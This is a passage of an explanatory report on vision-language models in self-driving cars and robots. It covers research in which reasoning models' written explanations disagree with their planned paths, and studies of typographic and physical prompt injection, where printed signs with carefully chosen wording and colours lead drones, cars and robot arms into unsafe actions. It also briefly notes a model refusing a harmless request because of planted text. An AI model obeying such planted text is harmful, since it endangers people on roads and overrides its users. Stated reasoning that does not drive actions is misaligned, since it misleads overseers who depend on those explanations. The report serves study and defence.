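Still, the language model's answers were fragile. It judged one billboard normal, reasoning that an autonomous vehicle should obey stop signs, but changing the order of the items in the description reversed that answer. Because it received only phrases describing the scene, it also missed most of the object detector's mistakes. It flagged 9% of them, while the standard method flagged 80% with a similar number of false alarms. In one scene, the detector described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and a car that trusted this description would have driven past the sign without stopping.

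Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, later gave images of these simulated scenes directly to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It flagged 62% of the frames that contained an obviously misplaced object, such as an elephant on the road, but only 30% of the truck frames and 12% of the billboard frames. False alarms were rare, at 3% to 8%. These rates look much worse than the earlier ones partly because each frame was counted separately. Even so, a car that gets the right answer in only one frame out of eight needs a rule for deciding when to trust that answer.

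### A thousand rare scenes

In both of these studies, the language model only raised alarms. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested models that also plan a path. For their KITScenes LongTail dataset, they recorded 1,000 nine-second scenarios in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They looked for road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A model receives the car's movements over the first four seconds, camera images and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and has to plan the car's path for the remaining five seconds.

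Scores run from 0 to 10 and depend on which of several reference paths the plan most resembles. A path like the expert driver's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction gets 4, leaving the road gets 1, and a crash gets 0. A partial match gets part of the score, so a plan that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed path gets 5.25. A plan that matches none of the references usually gets 3.5, and uncomfortable driving lowers the score by up to two points.

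On the 400 test scenarios, three driving models without language reasoning scored 3.29, 3.52 and 2.74. Four that reason in words scored 3.13 (AutoVLA), 3.91 (OneVL), 4.69 (Alpamayo 1.5) and 5.06 (Alpamayo 2). Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare situations, and their scores were about one point higher on average. But AutoVLA scored lower than two of the models without reasoning, and Alpamayo 2, the highest scorer, had a median score of only 3.5.

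The comparison also can't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the models differ in age, size and training data. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to change only the reasoning within a model, as Wagner and colleagues did later in the study.

### When the words and the path disagree

First they measured how often a model's planned path matched its explanation. They split each plan into its first three seconds and last two, then used simple rules to classify the steering and acceleration in each part, which gave four actions per scenario. To classify the explanation, a small language model converted the relevant passage into a list of numbers, and software chose the driving action whose list was most similar. The plan agreed completely with the explanation only if all four actions matched.

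The tests covered the four driving models, three models built for robots, and three small general-purpose models. The last two columns of the table compare each model's planned path with a path built from its stated actions.

| Model | Complete agreement | Average agreement per action | Score of planned path | Score of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
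| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (robots) | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (robots) | 44% | 77% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER (robots) | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 71% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 61% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

Complete agreement ranged from 3% to 50%, and was only 14% for Alpamayo 2, the best planner. It was at most 42% when the general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

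Requiring all four actions to match makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If each action matched 77% of the time independently, all four would match only 35% of the time. More than half of Alpamayo 2's individual actions did match. But a car that brakes as stated and steers the wrong way has still not followed its explanation, so the strict measure is reasonable to report.

Misreading of the explanations probably isn't the main cause, since the software matched 99% of reworded English commands to the right action. The Alpamayo results may be an exception. Wagner and colleagues ran the driving models with their usual style of explanation, but explicitly asked the other six models for the reasons behind their steering and acceleration. If Alpamayo's explanations were vague about some of the four actions, its agreement would look lower.

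To test whether a model's words were better than its planned path, Wagner and colleagues built a simple controller that turns commands such as "decelerate" into a path, then scored this path against the one the model had planned. When the two differed and one scored higher, the path built from the words was the better one 86% of the time for AutoVLA, 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 60% and 80% for six other models. It was better only 46% of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 38% for Alpamayo 2. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of the models choose good actions but translate them poorly into paths.

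That conclusion seems to give the reasoning too much credit. The controller had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its braking and steering on expert driving from the same dataset. The general-purpose and robot models had no built-in path decoder, so they had to write out their paths as coordinates, which language models do badly. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the layout of driving scenes correctly, but gave accurate coordinates only 2.4% of the time. A model's path can therefore score lower than its stated actions just because the model is bad at geometry. For GPT-5.6 Luna, switching to the stated actions raised the average score by only 0.05, less than the variation between runs.

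Short commands also leave out a lot of detail. "Decelerate," for example, doesn't specify how hard to brake. When Wagner and colleagues reduced the expert driver's actual path to the same few commands and ran those through the controller, the result scored only 5.93 out of 10. This loss of detail may be why the Alpamayo models, whose decoders plan precise paths, did better than their own explanations.

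### Removing and scrambling the explanation

If the explanation guides the path, removing it should make the driving worse. Wagner and colleagues hid the explanation from the decoder in both Alpamayo models and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating one. Scores rose slightly for Alpamayo 1.5 (from 4.69 to 4.81), Alpamayo 2 (5.06 to 5.10) and AutoVLA (3.13 to 3.30), and fell slightly for OneVL (3.91 to 3.85).

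They also made the Alpamayo models' explanations increasingly random until they were nonsense. The planned paths got only moderately worse and mostly remained sensible, probably because the decoder was relying on the images instead. In OneVL, the text can't guide the path at all, because a separate component produces the text from reasoning that the network has already completed in numerical form.

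The reasoning models' higher scores in the first comparison must therefore have come mainly from better training, better decoders or reasoning that never appears in the text, rather than from the explanations they generated while driving.

Brachman and Levesque's distinction between having knowledge and applying it describes much of this well. In an example from the study, a model's explanation says that the right side of its lane is closed ahead and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, but its path continues straight at the same speed. The model identifies the closure in time and reaches the right conclusion, but the conclusion does not change what the car would do. This is very close to the "fact calculator" that Brachman and Levesque described.

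The Alpamayo models are harder to classify. Their planned paths were often better than their written explanations, so they may be applying knowledge that the explanations leave out. An engineer who read only the explanations would get a poor idea of how these models drive.

### Making the words count

One remedy is to make the words harder for the steering network to ignore. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. The first reasons about the scene and condenses its conclusion into a single instruction, such as to accelerate and make a wide left turn while watching the junction. The second receives the camera image and this instruction, but not the reasoning or the original route command, and outputs the path. For training, another language model used the car's recorded speed and heading to make the usual coarse labels more specific, such as by describing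 a rapid slowdown with a slight move to the right.

In closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, the system got an overall driving score of 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, the best earlier model in the comparison. Using two models with the old labels accounted for 2.87 points of the gain, and the new labels and reasoning added the other 1.90. The gain was larger on 80 routes with hazards that are rare on real roads.

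| Hazard | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.66 | 96.50 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.86 | 100.00 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.91 | 86.33 |
| Emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.00 | 76.00 |
| Roadside cyclist | 10 | 88.00 | 88.00 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100.00 | 95.00 |
| All eleven kinds | 80 | 83.87 | 91.91 |

The improvement in construction zones is large, but it was measured on ten routes. It also doesn't show that the system can handle unfamiliar situations, because most Bench2Drive scenarios are of familiar kinds. SimLingo did much worse on the altered routes of Fail2Drive, a test that did not include SteerVLA. Gao and colleagues report that their system recovers poorly when a wrong move, such as an early lane change, puts it in a position its training data did not cover.

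Another approach uses words only during training. Huang and colleagues collected 20,000 difficult clips from the fleet of Motional, a self-driving car company, in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Language models drafted explanations of the clips, and people checked and corrected the drafts. The explanations covered where things were, why the driver acted as they did, and what might have happened otherwise.

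Huang and colleagues then trained several copies of one driving model, which differed only in the explanations they learned from. The copy trained without explanations scored 64.98 out of 100 for planning. Training on all three kinds of explanation raised the score to 73.09 and reduced the average distance between the planned and recorded paths from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. None of these models generated text while planning. Another version, trained on the explanations of drivers' decisions, did generate text while planning and scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for a similar model that did not.

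This may explain why removing the text made so little difference in the KITScenes study. The explanations could help mostly during training, by directing the network to the parts of a scene that matter. Similarly, a learner driver who has been taught why to slow down near a parked ice-cream van doesn't have to recite the reason each time.

Training on similar roads still mattered more than the ability to reason. UniAD, an older model without language reasoning, scored 55.65 after training on these clips, while Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on them, scored 50.45. In the KITScenes test, where neither model had that advantage, Alpamayo 1.5 scored much higher.

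Explanations can also fail because they have little connection to the image. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to point to each object that should affect the decision before explaining its effect and planning a path. To do this, they labeled about 416,000 frames of difficult driving recorded by Waymo. Across eight models, a score based on human ratings of possible paths rose by an average of 1.60 points.

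Most of that average gain came from models that had been weak drivers. The four general-purpose and robot models gained 2.2 points on average, and the four driving models about 1.0. Bao and colleagues also trained three of the models on explanations without the step of pointing to the evidence. Compared with that training, pointing added 0.71 points for Alpamayo 1.5, but only 0.21 for a small Cosmos-Reason2 model and 0.10 for Qwen3-VL.

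### Time to reason

Reasoning is slow and driving requires split-second decisions, a conflict that Yu and colleagues regard as unresolved. The table shows how long several systems take to produce a plan and how far a car travels in that time at 30 mph. The teams used different hardware, so small differences between their times mean little.

| System | Time per plan | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
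| Huang and colleagues' model, without text | 0.20 s | 9 ft |
| A similar model, with text | 1.71 s | 75 ft |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 s | 110 ft |
| Models trained on AnchorReasoning | 4.5 to 7.0 s | 196 to 308 ft |

SteerVLA produced a new plan 20 times per simulated second, which was possible only because the simulation could pause traffic while the system computed. On a real road it would have to plan in real time, and Gao and colleagues did not try to speed it up.

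Faster versions are possible. NVIDIA's model took 99 milliseconds in road tests, according to *Alpamayo-R1*. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that the same model took 704 milliseconds in a different setup, and that software changes cut this to 155 milliseconds. The faster version was also slightly more accurate when the model produced a single path.

How much the delay matters depends on the situation. Cruise's car moved off again less than two seconds after it hit a woman, so a model that took 1.71 seconds would barely have had time to stop it. A car at a traffic light that has been red for five minutes has time to reason for seven seconds. A design like Waymo's, with a fast component and a slower reasoning component, could handle both situations, provided that the slower component's conclusions actually affect how the car drives.

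### From clips to roads

Apart from SteerVLA's simulator tests, the planning scores in these studies come from short recordings. The model proposes a path of about five seconds and software scores it, but the car never drives it, so other road users don't react and a small early error can't grow into a large one. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with a closed-loop driving score in CARLA and found a correlation of 0.59, which means each score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. In the nuReasoning score, similarity to the recorded human driver counts for half of the part that measures driving quality, so a sensible plan loses points if it differs from what the driver did.

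The KITScenes study also provides little evidence about the best that general-purpose language models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small, fast models, and gave each a single image from the front camera, while the driving models used all the cameras. A stronger model would probably reason better about a strange scene and might write better coordinates too. It would also be slower, but it wouldn't have to run in the car, because it could write explanations for training a smaller model, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for Huang and colleagues.

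There is much less evidence from cars on real roads. *Alpamayo-R1* reports successful urban road tests. In its simulations, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that planned without reasoning. The road tests show that such a model can run in a moving car. To show that it handles rare events better, NVIDIA would need to drive a very large number of miles or stage those events on a track.

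The same training made the model's explanations and actions 37% more consistent with each other by NVIDIA's measure. Yet two later Alpamayo models had some of the lowest agreement between explanations and actions in the KITScenes study. The two teams measured agreement differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer's own consistency score is a poor guide to how a model will behave on roads outside the developer's tests.

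Waymo's experience is the most relevant because its design includes a vision-language model, but the company has not explained whether or how the model contributed when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. Comparing a log of the model's output with each planned path would show whether the model missed the closures or had too little influence on the path.

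## Can printed words mislead a machine that reads signs?

A vision-language model can read a detour sign that no engineer has written a rule for. But this ability also lets someone mislead it with ordinary words, without calculating a pattern of stickers.

### A label on an apple

The best-known early example involves CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to describe such "typographic attacks".

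CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It turns an image into one list of numbers and a phrase into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and phrase belong together. To classify a picture, software compares the picture's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest match. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* explains that parts of the network respond to an idea in any form. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Adding a note that reads "iPod" to a picture of an apple therefore makes the picture's list more like the list for an iPod, and the closest match may then be "iPod" even though the apple is visible.

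Later models have the same weakness. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, cite a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. They also put stickers naming a target object, such as a cup, in a simulated home where a robot had to fetch that object. The stickers misled the robot in 40 of 59 runs, and it often delivered the wrong object. The robot stored the false label in its map of the home, so the error remained even when it could no longer see the sticker. Some production cars similarly keep road signs in memory.

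The robot's standard detector doesn't respond to text in this way, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP and let its output override the detector's. Their result applies to robots that identify objects with CLIP or a similar model.

### Signs that give orders

The word on the apple acted as false evidence about the object. *QuISE* (2026) points out that a model may also take text in an image as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on drones and vehicles.

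In one task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one. In another, a drone was looking for a particular police car, and the attacker labelled a different car. The driving task used DriveLM, a system that prompts a language model with a series of questions about street images, ending with what the car should do.

The researchers designed each sign by having one language model propose short phrases, then adding each phrase to sample images to see how the target model responded. Software then searched for the phrase and colours that worked on the most images. The table shows how often the target model gave the attacker's chosen output on new images, with and without the signs. For the last two rows, the team printed the signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera while another vehicle blocked the car's way.

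| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Accept the wrong car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Take the wrong driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

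The signs affected GPT-4o more than InternVL, a smaller open model, probably because GPT-4o reads text better. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign at all, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

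In one explanation for the robot car, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed, and based its command on the sign.

### How words differ from stickers

A printed command, unlike the 2017 stickers, works through its meaning, so a passer-by can read it too, and the attacker doesn't need access to the network's internals. Burbano and colleagues assumed only that the attacker could query the model and knew the standing instructions its operator had given it. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled the driving system.

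Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, a poor phrase in well-chosen colours misled GPT-4o in 6% of images, a good phrase in plain colours in 26%, and a good phrase in well-chosen colours in 73%. Appearance still mattered, since one sign telling the car to go while pedestrians were crossing failed at first but worked in a different colour. The team also tested a conventional pixel pattern covering 5.5% of the picture, which worked in only 10% of landing images, but the comparison is rough because they used a third model.

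Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker with even less to work with, who knows the system's name but not what its user has asked for, and can't test anything on it beforehand. The researchers put messages addressed to the system by name on everyday objects such as paper bags. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the messages worked 80% to 98% of the time, depending on which of six models was choosing the route.

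Distance and angle weakened the effect. For GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, and to 12% when the camera viewed the message from 60 degrees to the side. A car on a road has to react from much further away, so the text would have to be far larger, and more people would notice it.

Text that contains no driving command can also distort a model's description of a place. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, put objects such as whiteboards in a real office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood, with text telling the model to describe the scene as something else. The instruction worked in 52% of images on one model and 56% on another.

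None of these studies tested a production car. They used general-purpose models, most of them from 2024 or 2025, so the rates for the best models of late 2026 may be quite different. A model built for driving might respond less to a sign if it relies only partly on its written reasoning, as the Alpamayo models do. However, the sign would also appear in the camera image that guides its path.

### Noticing a note and obeying it

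Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, separated two requirements for a successful attack. They put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, then photographed the table and asked three models for a plan. The arm never carried out any of the plans. The 5,670 trials were ten near-identical repeats of 567 different tests.

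Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or work area never worked. Notes written as if they had the authority of an operator, a safety rule or the control system worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the user's command. Surprisingly, including the full sorting rule in the command made things worse. Notes proposing a different rule had no effect with the simpler commands but succeeded in up to 38% of trials with the full rule.

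In almost every successful attack, the model mentioned the note in its reasoning. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it obeys

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys when it does | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
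| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini have similar totals, but GPT-4o usually avoided the trap without mentioning the note, while Gemini more often mentioned it and rejected it. A robot that stays safe because it overlooks notes will also overlook useful ones.

Simple defences worked well in this test. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. Masking all text before the model received the image stopped every attack. Neither measure harmed the sorting, but the robot did not need to read anything on the table. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that masking could cause problems when a robot has to read labels, such as those on medicines.

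### "Road Closed" and "Turn right"

A self-driving car can't ignore all roadside text. If a passenger has told it to drive ahead, it should still stop at a "Road Closed" sign but carry on past an advertisement that says "Turn right", even though both contradict the passenger. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty "trust boundary confusion".

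A list of permitted words wouldn't solve the problem, because the right response to the same words depends on where they are. "Turn right" is a useful direction next to a roadblock, irrelevant on a car park's sign, and possibly an attack near a cliff edge. To tell these apart, a driver considers who probably put the sign there, who it is meant for and what would happen if the car followed it. This is common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it. Checking credentials wouldn't work well either because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, a machine on a public street can't identify in advance everyone who may have a good reason to direct it.

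Chang and colleagues edited photographs of real streets to create both situations. An unprotected system got both wrong, turning right for the advertisement and driving on at "Road Closed". In a test with a real robot arm, GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, but refused a harmless request because a nearby artwork contained an instruction to stop.

The team also tested seven models on 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot cases. Some of the added text was useful, such as a notice that a microwave was out of order. The rest was misleading, with instructions to do something harmful or unrelated. Most of the models could read the text but usually followed the user's command regardless. The high success rates in *CHAI* came under different conditions. Its driving system was asked an open question about what to do, while the text here was small, sat in a corner of the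 image, and competed with an explicit command.

### A separate step for judging the sign

Chang and colleagues' defence calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image without acting on them. The second compares this list with the user's command and a set of safety rules, then labels the text helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, using helpful text in place of the user's command and ignoring misleading text.

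The table shows how often each model followed the two kinds of text. The paper doesn't specify the task, but the percentages fit the 250 image-editing cases.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Misleading, defence | Useful, no defence | Useful, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
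| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Without the defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but it also ignored 96% of the useful text. Better reading alone didn't help much. With the listing step but no judging step, Gemini followed misleading text 36% of the time, up from 5.5%. The usual alternative is a filter that removes any embedded instruction. In tests on GPT-4o, it blocked all the misleading text and all the useful text.

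The three-step defence still loses some useful signs, though far fewer than the filter. With the defence, GPT-4o ignored 1% of plain notices and 19% of those in one of the more elaborate wordings, while DeepSeek-VL ignored 62% of useful text. Even a 1% loss could matter on the road, because a fleet that met 1,000 "Road Closed" signs a day would drive past ten of them.

The defence also takes time, because the three calls run one after another. If each call took 1.7 seconds, as the text-generating driving model tested by Huang and colleagues did, a car at 30 mph would travel about 225 feet before it had a plan. An attacker might be able to lengthen the delay with text placed in the scene. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long.

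Chang and colleagues supplied some of the system's judgement themselves by writing separate instructions for each kind of task, so the results don't show how well the model would judge a sign in a setting nobody had prepared it for. The evidence on driving consists of a few edited photographs.

The judging step works best when the surroundings contradict the text. In a landing test, it rejected a sign marking a roof as safe because there were people on the roof. Nothing in view contradicts a fake "Road Closed" sign on an empty street, and the sign would probably fool a human driver too. A cautious system could require more evidence for text that permits something risky than for text that forbids it, since a false prohibition usually causes only a detour. But anyone could then stop a robotaxi with a printed sign, even on a freeway.

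## Is missing common sense the right explanation?

Deciding whether to obey a roadside sign takes common sense by almost any definition. Researchers and companies disagree about whether a lack of common sense also explains the failures involving the flooded road, the closed lanes and the school buses, and about whether driverless cars need it before they carry passengers.

### The case that cars need it

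Brachman and Levesque argue that autonomous systems need common sense because they will always meet situations nobody predicted. "It's impossible to know in advance what's going to happen," Levesque says in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, so nobody can write a machine a complete manual. A driverless car still has to respond to each surprise, and they think it will respond reasonably only if it has common sense. They therefore oppose releasing autonomous systems without it. In an earlier TechTarget interview, Brachman said this matters most for systems that run without direct human oversight and could do harm.

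The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a similar case for years. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he calls the problem "edge cases", meaning unusual circumstances that confuse learning algorithms, and expects more of them in more complicated tasks. He wants researchers to develop new methods, and people to stay involved until then, as they do on a 747, where the autopilot does most of the flying with a human crew on hand. Brachman and Levesque cite a 2019 book by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis as another argument that common sense is what is missing.

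Latapie (2025) argues in *Common Sense Is All You Need* that without common sense, self-driving cars will improve by smaller and smaller steps at growing cost and never reach Level 5, the top of the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, while a Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, does so only within set limits. Latapie sees the remote staff behind today's robotaxis as a sign that a lack of common sense is holding the cars back. He also quotes Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, who said that AI systems "still lack the general common sense of a cat". Latapie finds the comparison encouraging because if every animal has common sense, a machine should be able to acquire it.

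Latapie argues that larger models and more data are no longer enough, citing three computer vision tests whose best scores had barely moved for about a year. Those scores were around 65% for finding objects in photographs (COCO), 87% for spotting unusual events in surveillance video (UCF-Crime) and 11% for locating actions in longer videos (ActivityNet).

This is weak evidence. A year is a short time, and scores can also stall because researchers have moved on to other tests or because the test's labels contain errors. More importantly, all three tests measure perception, and better detection scores wouldn't have helped a driving model like PlanT 2.0, which failed at blocked roads even when given the exact position of every object. Success rates on Bench2Drive, the simulated driving test, have risen steeply, which is hard to call a plateau even if better designs explain part of the rise.

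Latapie may still be right about Level 5, which the industry has not reached. But a company doesn't need Level 5 to run a useful taxi service, and a car that stays at Level 4 can keep getting safer.

### Getting it from larger models, or managing without it

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that a large enough network will pick up the missing judgement from data. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), they describe their end-to-end systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. Brachman and Levesque gave this view some support in the later TechTarget interview. They were cautiously excited that language models could find connections in huge amounts of text, which had been only a hope when their book came out in early 2022. But Levesque added that knowing the right things and reciting them on request wouldn't be enough, because a system's principles have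 to guide what it does.

Waymo disagrees with its rivals for a different reason. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He said that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, that a car on the road has no refresh button, and that better AI can't make up for poor sensors. Waymo has the most driverless experience of any American company, so its opinion deserves some weight. But as Axios points out, the standards it recommends would also favour a company with its head start, and the interview gives no results for the systems it rejected.

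Companies that sell driving software also have a commercial interest in blaming a lack of common sense. In Highways News' *Self-driving cars lack common sense, says Autobrains CEO*, the head of Autobrains, which is developing "agentic AI" for automated driving systems, calls common sense one of the biggest gaps in autonomous driving.

Koopman emphasizes safety engineering. In his view, a car doesn't need to understand every surprise as long as it can recognize one and has a safe action to take next. Engineers can specify and test this much more easily than common sense. But which action is safe also depends on the situation. After a collision, a Cruise car pulled over, which is often sensible, but it dragged a woman along the road as it did so.

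Stopping can also cause trouble. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks describes driving to the end of his one-way street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and finding the only street he could legally turn into closed for construction. The only fully legal choice was to stay where he was, but he drove the wrong way down a one-way street, as most people would. He noted that if empty cars obeyed the law there, they would accumulate at the junction until someone came to clear them.

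Brooks, a roboticist, treats this partly as a legal problem. Even a car that reasoned as well as he did would need permission to break a traffic rule, and a legislature or regulator would have to decide when to allow it. He expected cars with nobody inside to be a very long way off, which proved too pessimistic when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But robotaxis still fail to handle police gestures and blocked roads, two of the main difficulties he listed.

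### Does the phrase explain anything?

Saying that the car drove between the cones because it lacked common sense is circular if the only evidence that it lacked common sense is that it drove between the cones. A medical student in a Molière play makes the same mistake when he explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Brachman and Levesque partly concede this. The point of their paper, they write, is that the question of what common sense is "has not been sufficiently answered". They meant their definition as a starting point for research.

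People also mean different things by "common sense". Brachman and Levesque want a machine to draw on everyday knowledge gained from experience, while Latapie wants it to start with as little prior knowledge as possible and learn from the situation in front of it. Latapie counts recognising a stop sign under graffiti as common sense, so on his definition the 2017 sticker experiment would be a clear example of its absence. On Brachman and Levesque's definition, the experiment mainly shows poor perception. LeCun's example of a cat suggests a third meaning, because a cat can tell that a wall blocks its way, which some of the simulated driving models could not, but it can't understand why a police officer is holding up a hand.

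Engineers should be able to use an explanation to work out which repair would succeed. "Poor perception" meets this standard because it implies that the car would have behaved properly if it had labelled the scene correctly. "No common sense" could meet it too, if it meant that the car lacked one general ability and that adding it would fix the failures involving floods, hand signals and school buses together. This hasn't been tested, because nobody has added such an ability to a car. Uber and Waymo programmed specific fixes. Some worked and some didn't, as we would expect whether or not one missing ability caused all the failures.

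If Brachman and Levesque's narrower claim is right, and the problem is applying knowledge rather than having it, then giving a system more facts will change little until those facts affect its actions. The studies of driving models that reason in words found roughly what this claim predicts, so the distinction between having knowledge and applying it explains more than the phrase "missing common sense" does.

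Latapie accuses developers of having a plan with a step marked "magic happens here", in which they expect common sense to emerge from gradual improvement. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own proposals. He recommends new tests, a redesigned software stack and closer work with cognitive scientists, but none of these specifies how a machine would get from camera images to a sensible decision.

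### Would the missing fact have prevented the failure?

*Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that a Waymo car detected a flooded road but drove on, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Moving water 12 to 18 inches deep can sweep away most vehicles, according to Axios' *These San Antonio roads see the most flood rescues* (2026). We don't know whether Waymo's software contained anything like this fact, but the fact would have helped only if it had outweighed whatever made the software keep going.

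The same is true of people. San Antonio tells drivers "Turn Around, Don't Drown", and many drive into the water anyway. School buses provide better evidence, because researchers have asked drivers why they illegally pass stopped ones. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* cites an NHTSA study in which more than 30% said they didn't care, 25% that they were in a hurry, 12% that they were distracted, and 24% that they didn't know the law. Teaching every driver the law would therefore solve at most about a quarter of the problem.

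Waymo's cars also had the equivalent of that knowledge, but another rule overrode it, much as a person who is late may break a law they know.

The Uber crash in Tempe is the best example of a system lacking an everyday fact, because its software did not properly account for people crossing in the middle of the road. But engineers also had to change how the software tracked objects. Collecting more everyday facts alone would probably have prevented few of the other failures.

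### Do people do better in the same situation?

Many human drivers are less sensible than the one critics usually compare a robotaxi with. Of the 330 people who died in American floods from 2021 to 2023, 160 were driving, according to weather service figures in Butler Eagle's *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities*. In San Antonio, firefighters carried out 46 rescues between 2015 and 2025 at a single crossing of Salado Creek, the creek where a storm swept away the Waymo car. They handled 24 high-water calls during that storm, most for drivers who had stalled in floodwater, according to San Antonio Report's *San Antonio flooding leaves 1 dead after storms bring inches of rain*.

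We can't tell from these figures whether people or robotaxis are more likely to drive into a flood, because we don't know how many of each reached a flood and turned back. Some of the drivers also had no choice. In June 2025, fast-rising water swept people off an access road in the same city. But people clearly make the mistake of driving into standing water too.

The school bus comparison is closer because the same cameras on Austin's buses recorded both human drivers and Waymo cars. Between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, they caught about 8,000 illegal passes, 25 of them by Waymo cars. School Transportation News divides these counts by the number of vehicles. Greater Austin has 2.1 million vehicles, which gives one violation for every 263. Waymo had just over 100 cars there, which gives one for every four, a rate about 65 times as high.

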